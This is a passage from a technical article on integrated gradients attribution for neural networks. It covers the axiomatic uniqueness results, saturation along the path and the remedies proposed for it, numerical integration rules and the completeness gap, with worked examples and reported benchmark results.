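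The same mistake affected two other uniqueness claims, published in 2020 by Xu and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi. Both also used affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature is converted to different units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. This axiom does not exclude paths with laps, because a change of units just stretches the lap. For the function x₁x₂², Lundstrom and colleagues give such a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with attributions of −2/3 and 5/3. Adding non-decreasing positivity repairs these claims as well.

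The argument from symmetry also had a gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a method may use differently shaped paths for different inputs. For example, a method could follow the straight line whenever two features have equal input values and equal baseline values, and move x₁ first in all other cases. It would satisfy symmetry, which only concerns features with equal values, but would still assign 0 to x₁ and 6 to x₂ for the product at (2, 3).

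Affine scale invariance closes this gap. Changing units can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input into all ones, as long as every feature differs between the two. The path for (2, 3) must then be a stretched copy of the path for (1, 1). Symmetry forces the path for (1, 1) to be straight because all features have equal values at each end.

### What the later theorems assume

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove four characterizations, which are theorems stating that only integrated gradients meets a given list of conditions.

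| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods that use a single path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
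| All attribution methods with a baseline, for analytic models | Division of products of powers by exponent, continuity under polynomial approximation |

Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of change, meaning a feature's attribution divided by its change from the baseline. If the gradient for mileage in one model is no larger than the gradient for age in another everywhere between the baseline and the input, then mileage's attribution per unit of change must be no larger than age's. A feature that does not change must get zero attribution. In this form, the condition applies to smooth models. For networks with ReLUs, it must be either modified or combined with non-decreasing positivity.

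Analytic models are very smooth, and polynomials can closely approximate both the models and their gradients. The last characterization requires the polynomials' attributions to approach the model's as the approximation improves.

These conditions differ in how directly they assume the result. The first theorem excludes averages over several paths by assumption. The last one assumes the rule that integrated gradients uses for products of powers, so it adds only the extension from polynomials to other functions. The link is less obvious for proportionality, a rule about sums that also determines how to split a product. The product x₁x₂ equals half of (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂². At (2, 3), proportionality divides the 25 from the squared sum into 10 and 15. If we assign the 4 from x₁² to x₁ and the 9 from x₂² to x₂, subtracting them leaves 6 for each feature, and halving this gives (3, 3).

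Sarpong and Commey agree that reaching the same formula by several routes strengthens the case for it, but caution that each characterization "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". They are right about the class, since all four theorems consider only methods that compare one input with one baseline and return one number per feature, using only the function. But they overstate the point about the path, because three of the theorems do not assume a path and instead derive the straight line from their conditions.

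The theorems turn the choice of path into a choice of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely. In cost sharing, no rule can satisfy every desirable property, and they expect some applications to need axioms that exclude integrated gradients. Three proposals from 2026 depart from the formula in different ways, and each gives up at least one of the properties above.

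### Weighting the gradients

One might keep the straight line but give some parts of it more weight, for instance to play down noisy gradients near the baseline. Let g(α) again be the output a fraction α of the way along the path, and let w(α) be the weight on the gradients at that point. The attributions then add up to ∫₀¹ w(α)g'(α) dα, which falls short of the output difference by

∫₀¹ (1 − w(α)) g'(α) dα

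For the product at (2, 3), g'(α) is 12α. Weighting it by α gives a total of 4 instead of 6, and weighting it by 2α, which averages one, gives 8. A varying weight that averages one gives the right total if the output changes at a constant rate along the path. Otherwise, the excess in some places cancels the shortfall in others only by coincidence. Rescaling the attributions afterwards could make them add up to 6, but the scaling factor would depend on the model, so the method would no longer be linear.

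Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, show that some weighted averages of gradients give attributions with a meaningful total. They draw baselines at random from the straight line, compute integrated gradients from each one to the input, and average the results. The gradient at α counts only for baselines drawn before that point, so uniform sampling gives it weight α. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path, so the method is complete relative to that average instead of the output at the original baseline. In the product example the average output is 2, which explains the total of 4.

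The method is promoted as more stable. If the gradients contain independent random noise, it cuts the variance of each attribution to a third under uniform sampling, and simulations by Kamalov and colleagues confirm this. But its weights also shrink the attributions, halving them in a linear model, which was one of the three test functions. Halving the ordinary attributions would cut their variance to a quarter, so the new attributions are noisier relative to their size. The method can do better when the gradients grow towards the input, as they do for the product.

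### Paths through distributions

The straight line from the baseline to the input can pass through a region that has little to do with either. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) demonstrate this in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* with a function that has a single bump. They move the bump around a circle while keeping the input fixed. The integrated gradients change substantially when the bump crosses the line, even though the bump stays far from the input.

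Reveal-IG replaces the points on the path with probability distributions. For images, it starts with random pixel values, whose distribution roughly matches the data, and gradually concentrates the distribution around the image being explained. At each stage, a feature gets credit for how moving its mean and reducing its spread change the model's average output over the distribution. Moving the bump still changes these attributions, but by less.

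The contributions add up to the change in the average output, which can differ from the change in F between the two means. For example, if F = x² and the distribution of x goes from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the average output rises from 1 to 4.0625, because the average of x² is the mean squared plus the variance. The attribution to x is therefore 3.0625, whereas F(2) − F(0) is 4.

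In exchange, the signs of Reveal-IG's attributions seem more reliable. Murphy and Shrestha tested 1,000 photographs on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They restored and removed pixels in order of their positive attributions and measured the effect on the logit. Reveal-IG scored 0.234, compared with 0.076 for integrated gradients and 0.104 for the next best method. On sensitivity-n, which here tests whether the attributions for a random set of pixels predict the effect of removing them, Reveal-IG scored 0.080 against 0.020, which is better but still low.

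Results on tabular data were mixed, and KernelSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did better on several measures. Reveal-IG also needs more computation than integrated gradients. It took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165, and was roughly 1,000 times slower on a bicycle rental dataset.

### Credit for causes

Integrated gradients treats the features as separate quantities, even when one causes another. This can be a drawback in biology, where a network may base its prediction on the activity of one gene while the researcher wants to find the regulator that switched that gene on.

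*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of known causes to pass credit from a feature back to the features that cause it. The method trains an auxiliary model to predict each feature from its direct causes. It credits those causes with the part of the feature's change that they explain, and credits the feature itself with the rest. Suppose that F = x₂, and that x₂ rises by 2 for every unit of x₁, plus any independent change. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3), ordinary integrated gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The causal version gives 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, which still adds up to 3.

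This deliberately breaks the dummy axiom, since x₁ gets credit although the model never uses it. Michiels and colleagues describe their method as a path method that follows the causal graph, but it evaluates the model at the same points on the straight line as integrated gradients does. It differs in which features receive the credit at each point. A path method in the usual sense would satisfy the dummy axiom.

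In a simulation with known causes, the causal method ranked the features at the top of the causal graph almost perfectly by their true effects, but it had the advantage of being given the true causal equations instead of a trained auxiliary model. On real data from cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, it ranked the regulators that respond to the signal higher than integrated gradients did, while integrated gradients gave higher ranks to the genes whose activity had changed most.

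The method depends on the quality of the causal graph. In tests by Michiels and colleagues, missing or reversed links made the results worse, while unnecessary links did little harm. They recommend the method for finding causes in the data and advise against using it to debug a model. An insurer checking whether its model uses a driver's postcode, for example, needs the dummy axiom, because otherwise the postcode could get credit merely for influencing another feature.

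## Gradient saturation and what averaging does about it

Gradient times input gives a feature almost no credit when the model saturates, meaning that its output levels off before the feature reaches its input value. Averaging the gradient along the path fixes this in simple models. But in image classifiers, gradients can stay large where the output is flat and make up most of the attribution.

### Small models that saturate

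Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient at the input is 0, so gradient times input gives x an attribution of 0, even though the output rose by 1. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, equal to the change in output.

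Saturation can also make it misleading to test features by removing them one at a time. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the example of a network that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 1), both gradients are zero. Setting either feature to 0 lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the output stays at 1. Both the gradients and the removal test make the features look irrelevant, even though setting both features to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

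Integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. Both features equal α on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so their sum reaches the cap of 1 at the halfway point. Each gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so its average is 1/2, which is multiplied by the feature's change of 1. Similarly, if an insurer capped a surcharge at 100 dollars and a driver had two offences that would each reach the cap alone, integrated gradients would attribute 50 dollars to each offence.

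Averaging also helps when the output has only just started to rise. ReLU(x − 10) is zero up to x = 10 and then has a slope of 1. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but gradient times input is 10.1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 0.1, because the gradient is zero on all but the last 1% of the path. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this effect in a network that detects short patterns in DNA. With gradient times input, a pattern's score jumped once the match reached a certain strength and was then nearly the same for good matches and better ones. The score rose more gradually with integrated gradients.

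If the output is flat along the whole path, every gradient is zero and so is their average. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining large language models, counts this as a failure of integrated gradients. For ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 9, the attribution is zero, although the output would start to rise once x passed 10. This criticism seems too harsh, because the model returns 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no output difference to attribute. What the model would do at x = 11 is a separate question. The paper also notes that smooth activation functions have nearly flat regions, where the attributions are tiny instead of exactly zero.

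### Saturation in trained networks

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in an early version of the Inception image classifier. They took 30 random photographs and brightened each one gradually from black. For most of them, the probability of the top class had levelled off by α = 0.2, when the image had a fifth of its normal brightness. The scores before softmax and the activity of the network's intermediate layers levelled off too.

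The network recognised a reflex camera in one photograph with a probability of 0.994. The pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the network could recognise the camera without them. At low brightness, the largest gradients were on the camera itself.

The researchers suggest that saturation is a by-product of successful training. Once a network has learned a feature well, typical inputs lie far from the boundary between classes, so small changes no longer matter. But the extent of saturation varies. In their chemistry network, the output was flat only on the last tenth of the path. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on images of handwritten digits, which suggests saturation was rare there.

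The usual explanation of integrated gradients builds on these output curves. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) states that integrating over a path "avoids problems with local gradients being saturated". The 2016 paper calls the large gradients at low brightness "the primary drivers of the final prediction score". This is true of the total, because completeness applies to any stretch of the path, so the attributions from a flat stretch add up to almost nothing. The individual attributions from that stretch need not be small, however.

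### How much the flat part contributes

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested whether the rising part of the path dominates the attributions. They used three classifiers and 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. For each photograph, they followed the logit of the correct class along the path from an all-zero baseline and split the path where the logit first passed 90% of its total rise. They computed the integral separately for each part, which gave two sets of attributions that add up to the ordinary integrated gradients. By completeness, the first set sums to 90% of the output difference and the second to 10%.

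They compared the size of the two sets by their norms, the square root of the sum of the squared attributions. Positive and negative values don't cancel in a norm, as they do in a plain sum. In Inception-v3, the norm of the flat part was about 2.5 times that of the rising part, even though the flat part accounted for only a tenth of the output difference. When they moved the split to 99% of the rise, the flat part's norm was still 1.6 times as large.

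| Average over 2,500 images | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point on the path where the logit passes 90% of its rise | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Norm of the flat part divided by norm of the rising part | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cosine similarity: rising part and flat part | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity: rising part and whole path | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity: flat part and whole path | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
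| Faithfulness: rising part | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Faithfulness: flat part | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Faithfulness: whole path | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Instability: rising part | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Instability: flat part | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Instability: whole path | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Cosine similarity measures how similar the patterns of two sets of attributions are, regardless of the attributions' size. It is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The rising and flat parts had fairly different patterns, and the ordinary integrated gradients resembled the flat part more than the rising part in all three networks.

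To test faithfulness, the researchers set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A ranking unrelated to the model would score about zero. To measure instability, they made small random changes to each image and recorded the largest resulting change in the attributions, relative to their original size. Attributions from the rising part of the path did better than those from the whole path on both measures in every network, by 11% to 17% on faithfulness.

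Miglani and colleagues explain the size of the flat part's contribution by its length. Individual gradients are smaller there, but there are more of them, since the flat part covers 72% of the path in Inception-v3. Length cannot fully explain the result for VGG-19, where the two parts are about equally long on average but the flat part's contribution is still 1.7 times as large, unless a few images with extreme ratios pull up the average. The flat part may also not be entirely flat, because it starts where the logit first passes 90% of its rise, and the logit could still overshoot and come back down.

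The three networks are convolutional image classifiers designed in 2014 and 2015. The ratio varies from 1.7 to 2.5 even among these, and it may differ in other architectures. Later work supports the practical result in related networks. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) compared the rising part alone with ordinary integrated gradients on ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt, using four measures based on adding or removing pixels. The rising part did better in all twelve comparisons. Outside image classification, *EAP-GP* (2025) addresses saturation in the search for circuits, the internal connections of a network that carry out a particular task.

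### Flat outputs and cancelling contributions

Features can still have an effect when the output is flat along the path. For example, take F = 10(x₁ − x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Both features equal α on the path, so the output is always zero. But the gradient is 10 for x₁ and −10 for x₂ at every point, so their attributions are 10 and −10, which add up to zero as completeness requires.

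An output can be flat along the path for two reasons. All the gradients may be zero, as they are beyond the cap in min(1, x₁ + x₂). In that case the flat stretch adds nothing to any attribution. Or the gradients may be large but their effects cancel when all the features move together, which means the gradient vector is perpendicular to the path.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues found cancellation along the path for a photograph. The output barely changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1, but the gradient remained large. Gradients in irrelevant directions often do not average out, even over such a long stretch, because the gradients at different points on the path resemble one another.

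Adding a third feature that saturates early gives a small model of what Miglani and colleagues observed:

F = 10(x₁ − x₂) + min(25x₃, 5)

As the features go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 5 over the first fifth of the path and then stays there. The attributions are 10, −10 and 5. The output completes 90% of its rise by α = 0.18. The path up to that point (the rising part) contributes 1.8, −1.8 and 4.5 to the attributions, and the rest (the flat part) contributes 8.2, −8.2 and 0.5. The norm of the flat part's contributions is 11.6, which is 2.2 times the rising part's 5.2.

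In this example, the large attributions from the flat part are correct. The features do not interact, so moving x₁ alone from 0 to 1 raises the output by 10 whatever the values of the other two, and moving x₂ alone lowers it by 10. Both real cancelling effects and noise would produce a large norm in the flat part, so the norm alone is not evidence of an error.

The faithfulness and stability scores are better evidence, and they suggest that the flat part contains both noise and real information about the model. The flat part is less stable than the rising part and predicts the effect of removing pixels less well, as one would expect of noise, but its faithfulness score is still more than half that of the rising part. However, Sundararajan and colleagues warn that when pixels are removed, the model's score may fall simply because the resulting image is unlike anything in the training data.

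### Remedies and what they give up

The simplest remedy, which Miglani and colleagues call Split IG, is to keep only the attributions from the rising part. These add up to 90% of the output difference, or whatever other share the user chooses as the threshold. The method is no longer linear, because the split point depends on the model. The attributions from the rising part are exactly the ordinary integrated gradients of the image at the split point, which for Inception-v3 is on average only 28% of the way from the baseline to the photograph. Split IG therefore explains how the network recognises a very faint version of the image rather than the photograph itself. Miglani and colleagues recommend using it alongside the ordinary attributions and plotting the output along the path to see how much of the curve is flat.

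Guided IG changes the path instead. At each step, it moves only the features with the smallest gradients (in practice the lowest 10%) among those that have not yet reached their input values. This is meant to avoid regions where the gradient is large for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe the path as following the steepest gradients.

The result is still an integral of gradients along a path, so it is complete. Sarpong and Commey write that it does not preserve symmetry, because the path depends on the gradients, but Kapishnikov and colleagues give a proof that it does. The proof is plausible, because two interchangeable features that start with equal values have equal gradients, so the rule selects both and they move together, provided that the software does not break the tie. The proof does not contradict the theorem that singles out the straight line,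 because that theorem concerns paths fixed without regard to the model.

Guided IG has practical drawbacks. Each step depends on the gradients at the previous one, so the steps for a single image cannot run in parallel. The path can also be much longer than the straight line and pass through strange images in which some pixels have their final values and others are still black. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this by forcing the path to return to the straight line at regular points, called anchors.

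The anchors mattered a great deal for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The researchers measured how well the attributions matched the areas people had marked on the retinal images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.833. Guided IG scored 0.619 without anchors, below a simple edge detector's 0.643, and 0.863 with 20 anchors. On ImageNet photographs, though, Guided IG did better without anchors. The score measures agreement with people, who may use different parts of an image than the network does.

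Walker and colleagues keep the straight-line path but multiply each gradient by the slope of the output at that point, so stretches where the output is flat contribute nothing. Their method, integrated decision gradients, outperformed ordinary integrated gradients, Split IG and Guided IG on all twelve tests. On ResNet-101, for example, it scored 0.592 when pixels were restored in order of importance, against 0.498 for integrated gradients and 0.547 for Guided IG.

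The method is not complete, contrary to the argument in their appendix. Its attributions add up to the average squared slope of the output along the path, which can differ from the change in output and cannot be negative. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as x goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 although the output rises by 1. (They state that ordinary integrated gradients also gives 2, but it gives 1.) If F = −x and x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1 but x gets an attribution of +1. The method may rank pixels well in images where the output mostly rises, but the size and sign of its attributions do not reliably describe the change in output.

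Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, restore the correct total in a different way. At each step, they divide the actual change in output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. They reason that each step combines a movement along the gradient, which changes the output, with a perpendicular movement, which does not and so adds only noise. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) describes the perpendicular movement as making zero net contribution, but it can involve large effects that cancel. In 10(x₁ − x₂), for example, the effects cancel when x₁ and x₂ change by the same amount, and the method would give both features zero.

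Their tests on 11 image classifiers showed consistent gains. On Inception-v3, restoring pixels in order of importance gave a score of 0.478, up from 0.348 for ordinary integrated gradients. But IDGI is not linear, and it can fail even on very simple models. For x₁ + x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 0), it gives each feature 1/2, although x₂ did not change. Its attributions also depend on the units of each feature. In the insurance example, 2,000 extra miles accounted for 40 dollars of a 340-dollar difference. IDGI would attribute about 6 dollars to mileage if the input were in thousands of miles, and almost nothing if it were in single miles. This is less of a problem for images, where all pixels use the same scale.

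Applying these methods to the model with three features shows how differently they treat the flat part:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total (output difference: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10 | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Split IG, 90% threshold | 1.8 | −1.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Guided IG | 10 | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 50 | −50 | 125 | 125 |
| IDGI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 5 |

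Guided IG agrees with ordinary integrated gradients here because the features do not interact, so the path makes no difference. The other three methods rank x₃ as the most important feature, although x₁ and x₂ each have twice its effect. IDGI also gives x₂ a positive attribution, even though raising x₂ lowers the output. Discarding the flat part of a real network's path improves the explanation if that part is mostly noise, but hides any real effects that cancel each other there.

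Researchers also disagree about which end of the path is noisier. The path-sampled method described earlier gives more weight to gradients near the input, which Kamalov and colleagues say is needed to filter out noise that accumulates near the baseline. But in the image classifiers that Miglani and colleagues tested, the part of the path near the input had the worse scores, so this method would give more weight to the worse part.

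### Logits and probabilities

Softmax adds another source of saturation, because a probability cannot rise above 1 however large the logit becomes. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which a sigmoid converts the logit x₁ + x₂ into a probability, which is 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0). At the input (50, 0), the probability is almost 1, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0.5. At (100, 100), it is again almost 1, but the two features share the increase and get 0.25 each. The attribution to x₁ has halved although its contribution to the logit has doubled from 50 to 100. They therefore recommend explaining the logit, especially when comparing attributions across inputs.

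Using a logit also has a drawback, because a class's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others. If a feature raises every logit by 5, it gets an attribution of 5 for each class but doesn't change any probability. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's average contribution across all classes, which leaves an attribution of 0 in this example.

Switching from the logit to the probability also changes how much the flat part of the path contributes. Miglani and colleagues show that softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class, and adds terms for the other logits. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If p is close to 1 by the time the output levels off, using the probability shrinks the gradients in the flat part much more than those in the rising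 part.

Suppose that F in the three-feature model is a logit, which a sigmoid converts into a probability. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993, and its attributions are 0.25 for x₁, −0.25 for x₂ and 0.49 for x₃. The attribution to x₁ is twice that of x₃ for the logit, but about half for the probability. The flat part accounts for about 80% of the attribution to x₁ for the logit and about 20% for the probability. Neither result is wrong, since they explain different outputs.

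Using the probability can also increase the influence of the flat part. With a thousand classes, p usually starts close to 0, and so does the factor p(1 − p). If p then levels off at 0.5, the factor is largest on the flat part, so the gradients there gain weight relative to those at the start of the path.

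## Computing the average and checking it against the output difference

The average gradient along the path rarely has a closed form for a neural network, so software estimates it from a finite number of points. As a result, the attributions only approximately add up to the output difference. The size of the discrepancy is the standard test of whether the software used enough points, but errors in different features can cancel in the sum.

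### The algorithm

Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each one:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ

A program computes this in four stages:

1. Create m interpolated inputs, where the k-th lies a fraction k/m of the way from the baseline to the input.
2. Run the model on these inputs in batches, and compute the gradient of the chosen output for every feature at each of them.
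3. Average the m gradients separately for each feature.
4. Multiply each average by the feature's distance from the baseline.

For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, ten steps give 3.3 for each feature, while the exact value is 3.

Computing the average takes m gradient calls, each with a forward and a backward pass through the model. One backward pass returns the gradients for all the features, so an image with 10,000 pixels needs no more calls than a form with ten entries. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) state in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* that an explanation takes 50 to 1,000 times as long as a prediction. The points on a straight line are known in advance, so the calls can run in parallel as far as memory allows. Averaging over many baselines converges more slowly, so it needs more calls.

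### Integration rules

The average gradient can be estimated by taking the gradient at the end, start, or midpoint of each step. For F = x² between 0 and 1, the gradient is 2x and the exact attribution is 1. With ten steps, the gradients at the right endpoints (0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) average 1.1. This is too high because the gradient rises within each step and is highest at the right endpoint. Left endpoints give 0.9, and midpoints give exactly 1 because the error in the first half of each step cancels the error in the second half.

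The trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights, chosen so that m points integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. Two points, at about 0.21 and 0.79, are enough for F = x³. *Integrated Gradients*, from the documentation of the explanation library Alibi, lists all five rules as options.

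The exact answer is 1 in every column of this table. The last column is for a function that is 0 up to x = 0.612, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.642, and stays at 1 after that.

| Rule, with ten steps or points | Gradient calls | x² | x³ | Steep rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoints | 10 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Right endpoints | 10 | 1.1 | 1.155 | 0 |
| Midpoints | 10 | 1 | 0.9975 | 0 |
| Trapezoidal | 11 | 1 | 1.005 | 0 |
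| Gauss–Legendre | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the gradient changes smoothly, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the endpoint rules and cuts the error of the midpoint and trapezoidal rules to a quarter. In networks with ReLUs, the gradient jumps at each bend, so the midpoint and trapezoidal rules lose some of their advantage. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) reports errors for the left-endpoint rule on a curved path learned by a generative model. For small photographs of birds, the sum of the attributions missed the output difference by 19.3% with 10 steps, 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200.

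Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, replace the ReLUs in a graph network with quadratic functions so that the logit is a polynomial. With four such layers, the gradient along the path has a degree of at most 15, so eight Gauss–Legendre points give the exact integral, apart from rounding. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four datasets and rose on the fifth. When the researchers tested the explanations by removing nodes, ordinary integrated gradients with 50 points did almost as well on the same networks, so the main benefit of exactness in this case was needing less computation.

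### Steep rises

In the last column of the table, every rule gives zero because no point falls on the rise. If the rise began at 0.592, the right endpoint at 0.6 would fall on it. The gradient there is about 33, so the estimate would be 3.3 instead of 1. With 100 steps, three points fall on the rise in either position and the estimate is correct.

The saturation experiments showed that an image classifier's output often does most of its rising early in the path. Bhat and Raychowdhury therefore divide the path into a few intervals, measure how much the class probability changes across each, and give each interval a number of steps proportional to the square root of that change. On Inception V3, even spacing needed 2.7 times as many steps as this method to bring the error in the sum below 0.02, and 3.6 times as many to bring it below 0.005.

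This gain may not carry over to the individual attributions. The allocation places few steps where the output is flat, but in image classifiers much of the attribution can come from those stretches, where the effects of different features cancel. Errors there may also cancel and so not show up in the sum. Walker and colleagues also concentrate steps where the output changes, and report that this has only a minor effect on ordinary integrated gradients.

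Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, place the points where the gradients change fastest. They average the absolute rates of change over all features, so opposite changes do not cancel. They choose the points once, from 200 images, and reuse them for about 40,000 others. On Inception V3 with 16 points, their method cut the average relative error in the sum from 71% to 40%. With 128 points it made almost no difference (6.6% against 6.5%), so the method mainly helps when there are few points.

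### The completeness gap

The completeness gap is the amount by which the computed attributions Aᵢ miss the output difference:

gap = |Σᵢ Aᵢ − (F(x) − F(x'))|

Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, can return this discrepancy for each input, with its sign, as the "convergence delta". The delta is in the units of the output, so its importance depends on how much the output changed. A gap of 0.01 is negligible for a premium in dollars, but it is half of the total change for a probability that rose by 0.02.

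Many researchers therefore divide the gap by the output difference. This relative gap is unreliable when contributions nearly cancel. For the driver with contributions of +310 and −300 dollars, a one-dollar gap is 10% of the $10 output difference but less than 0.2% of the contributions' combined size of $610. Comparing the gap with both quantities avoids mistaking a small error for a serious one.

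A gap that does not shrink as the number of steps grows usually has a cause other than too few steps. The model may have jumps, or the program may be comparing attributions for a logit with a difference in probabilities. Random operations meant only for training, such as dropout, can also cause a gap if they are left on.

A linear model is a good test of the code because its gradient is constant, so every rule should give a gap of zero. The formula that Bhat and Raychowdhury print for ordinary integrated gradients would fail this test. It adds m + 1 gradients but divides by m, so for F = x between 0 and 1 it gives 1.1 with ten steps instead of 1.

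### How many steps

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the output difference. They used 100 to 1,000 for their translation network, which they described as highly nonlinear. They advised developers to check the sum and add steps if it was too far off.

Recent step counts vary even more widely. The weather tool *GNN-VIEW* uses only four steps by default to stay responsive. For the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the output difference, but the gap exceeded 5% for some forecasts. The developers recommend eight steps on a machine with a graphics processor.

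At the other end of the range, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 500 steps for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and 1,000 for Qwen, whose gap shrank more slowly and less regularly. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, uses 512 steps for 123 baselines and 2,048 for another five. This takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every baseline used 2,048 steps. For image classifiers, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses Captum with 100 Gauss–Legendre points.

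The average gap can be small even when a few inputs have large gaps. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) reports the share of explanations that pass the 5% test. For one of its two networks, which predict a property of porous crystals, 96.4% passed with 256 steps and 99.2% with 512. Using more steps only for the inputs that fail takes less computation than using more steps for all of them.

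The necessary precision also depends on how people use the attributions. For x₁² + 4x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), ten right endpoints give attributions of 1.1 and 4.4 instead of the exact 1 and 4. The total is 10% too high, but the ranking and ratio are correct. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that attributes image classifications to concepts such as stripes, ranked concepts almost identically with 20 steps and with 300. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which detects text that an attacker has altered, the ranking of suspicious words stopped improving after 25 steps, but the detector's overall F1 score kept rising, from 0.803 at 10 steps to 0.839 at 100.

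### Errors that cancel in the sum

Attributions can be inaccurate even when their sum is close to the output difference. For F = x₁² − x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with ten right endpoints gives 1.1 and −1.1. These sum to zero, which matches the output difference, but each is off by 10%.

Feng and colleagues prove that the gap equals the error in integrating the slope of the output along the path. They give this as a reason to measure numerical error by the gap, but it also means the gap can miss errors in individual features' contributions. In the example, the output is zero everywhere on the path, so any rule integrates its slope exactly and the gap is zero. The gradients for x₁ and x₂ still change along the path, and the gap doesn't measure how accurately the rule integrates each of them.

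Swain and Singhi point out that the gap is a lower bound on the total error. The sum of the absolute errors of all the attributions is at least as large as the gap, but it can be much larger.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) compared approximate attributions with exact ones on three small image classifiers. If a network consists of ReLUs and other piecewise-linear operations, the path splits into segments on which the gradient is constant. Their algorithm finds the ends of these segments, takes one gradient in each, and weights it by the segment's length, which gives the exact integral. For the approximations, they used enough left endpoints for the attributions to sum to roughly the output difference, but the individual attributions were still wrong by 25% to 45% on average. The trapezoidal rule was more accurate with fewer points.

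The gap between the sum of the contributions and the output difference is not evidence of accuracy when a method forces it to zero. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's output probability among its layers, credits each step with the observed change in the output instead of an estimate from the gradient, so the contributions have the right sum however few steps the user chooses. Rescaling ordinary attributions to match the output difference also removes the gap, but it doesn't make their relative sizes more accurate.

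### Doubling the steps

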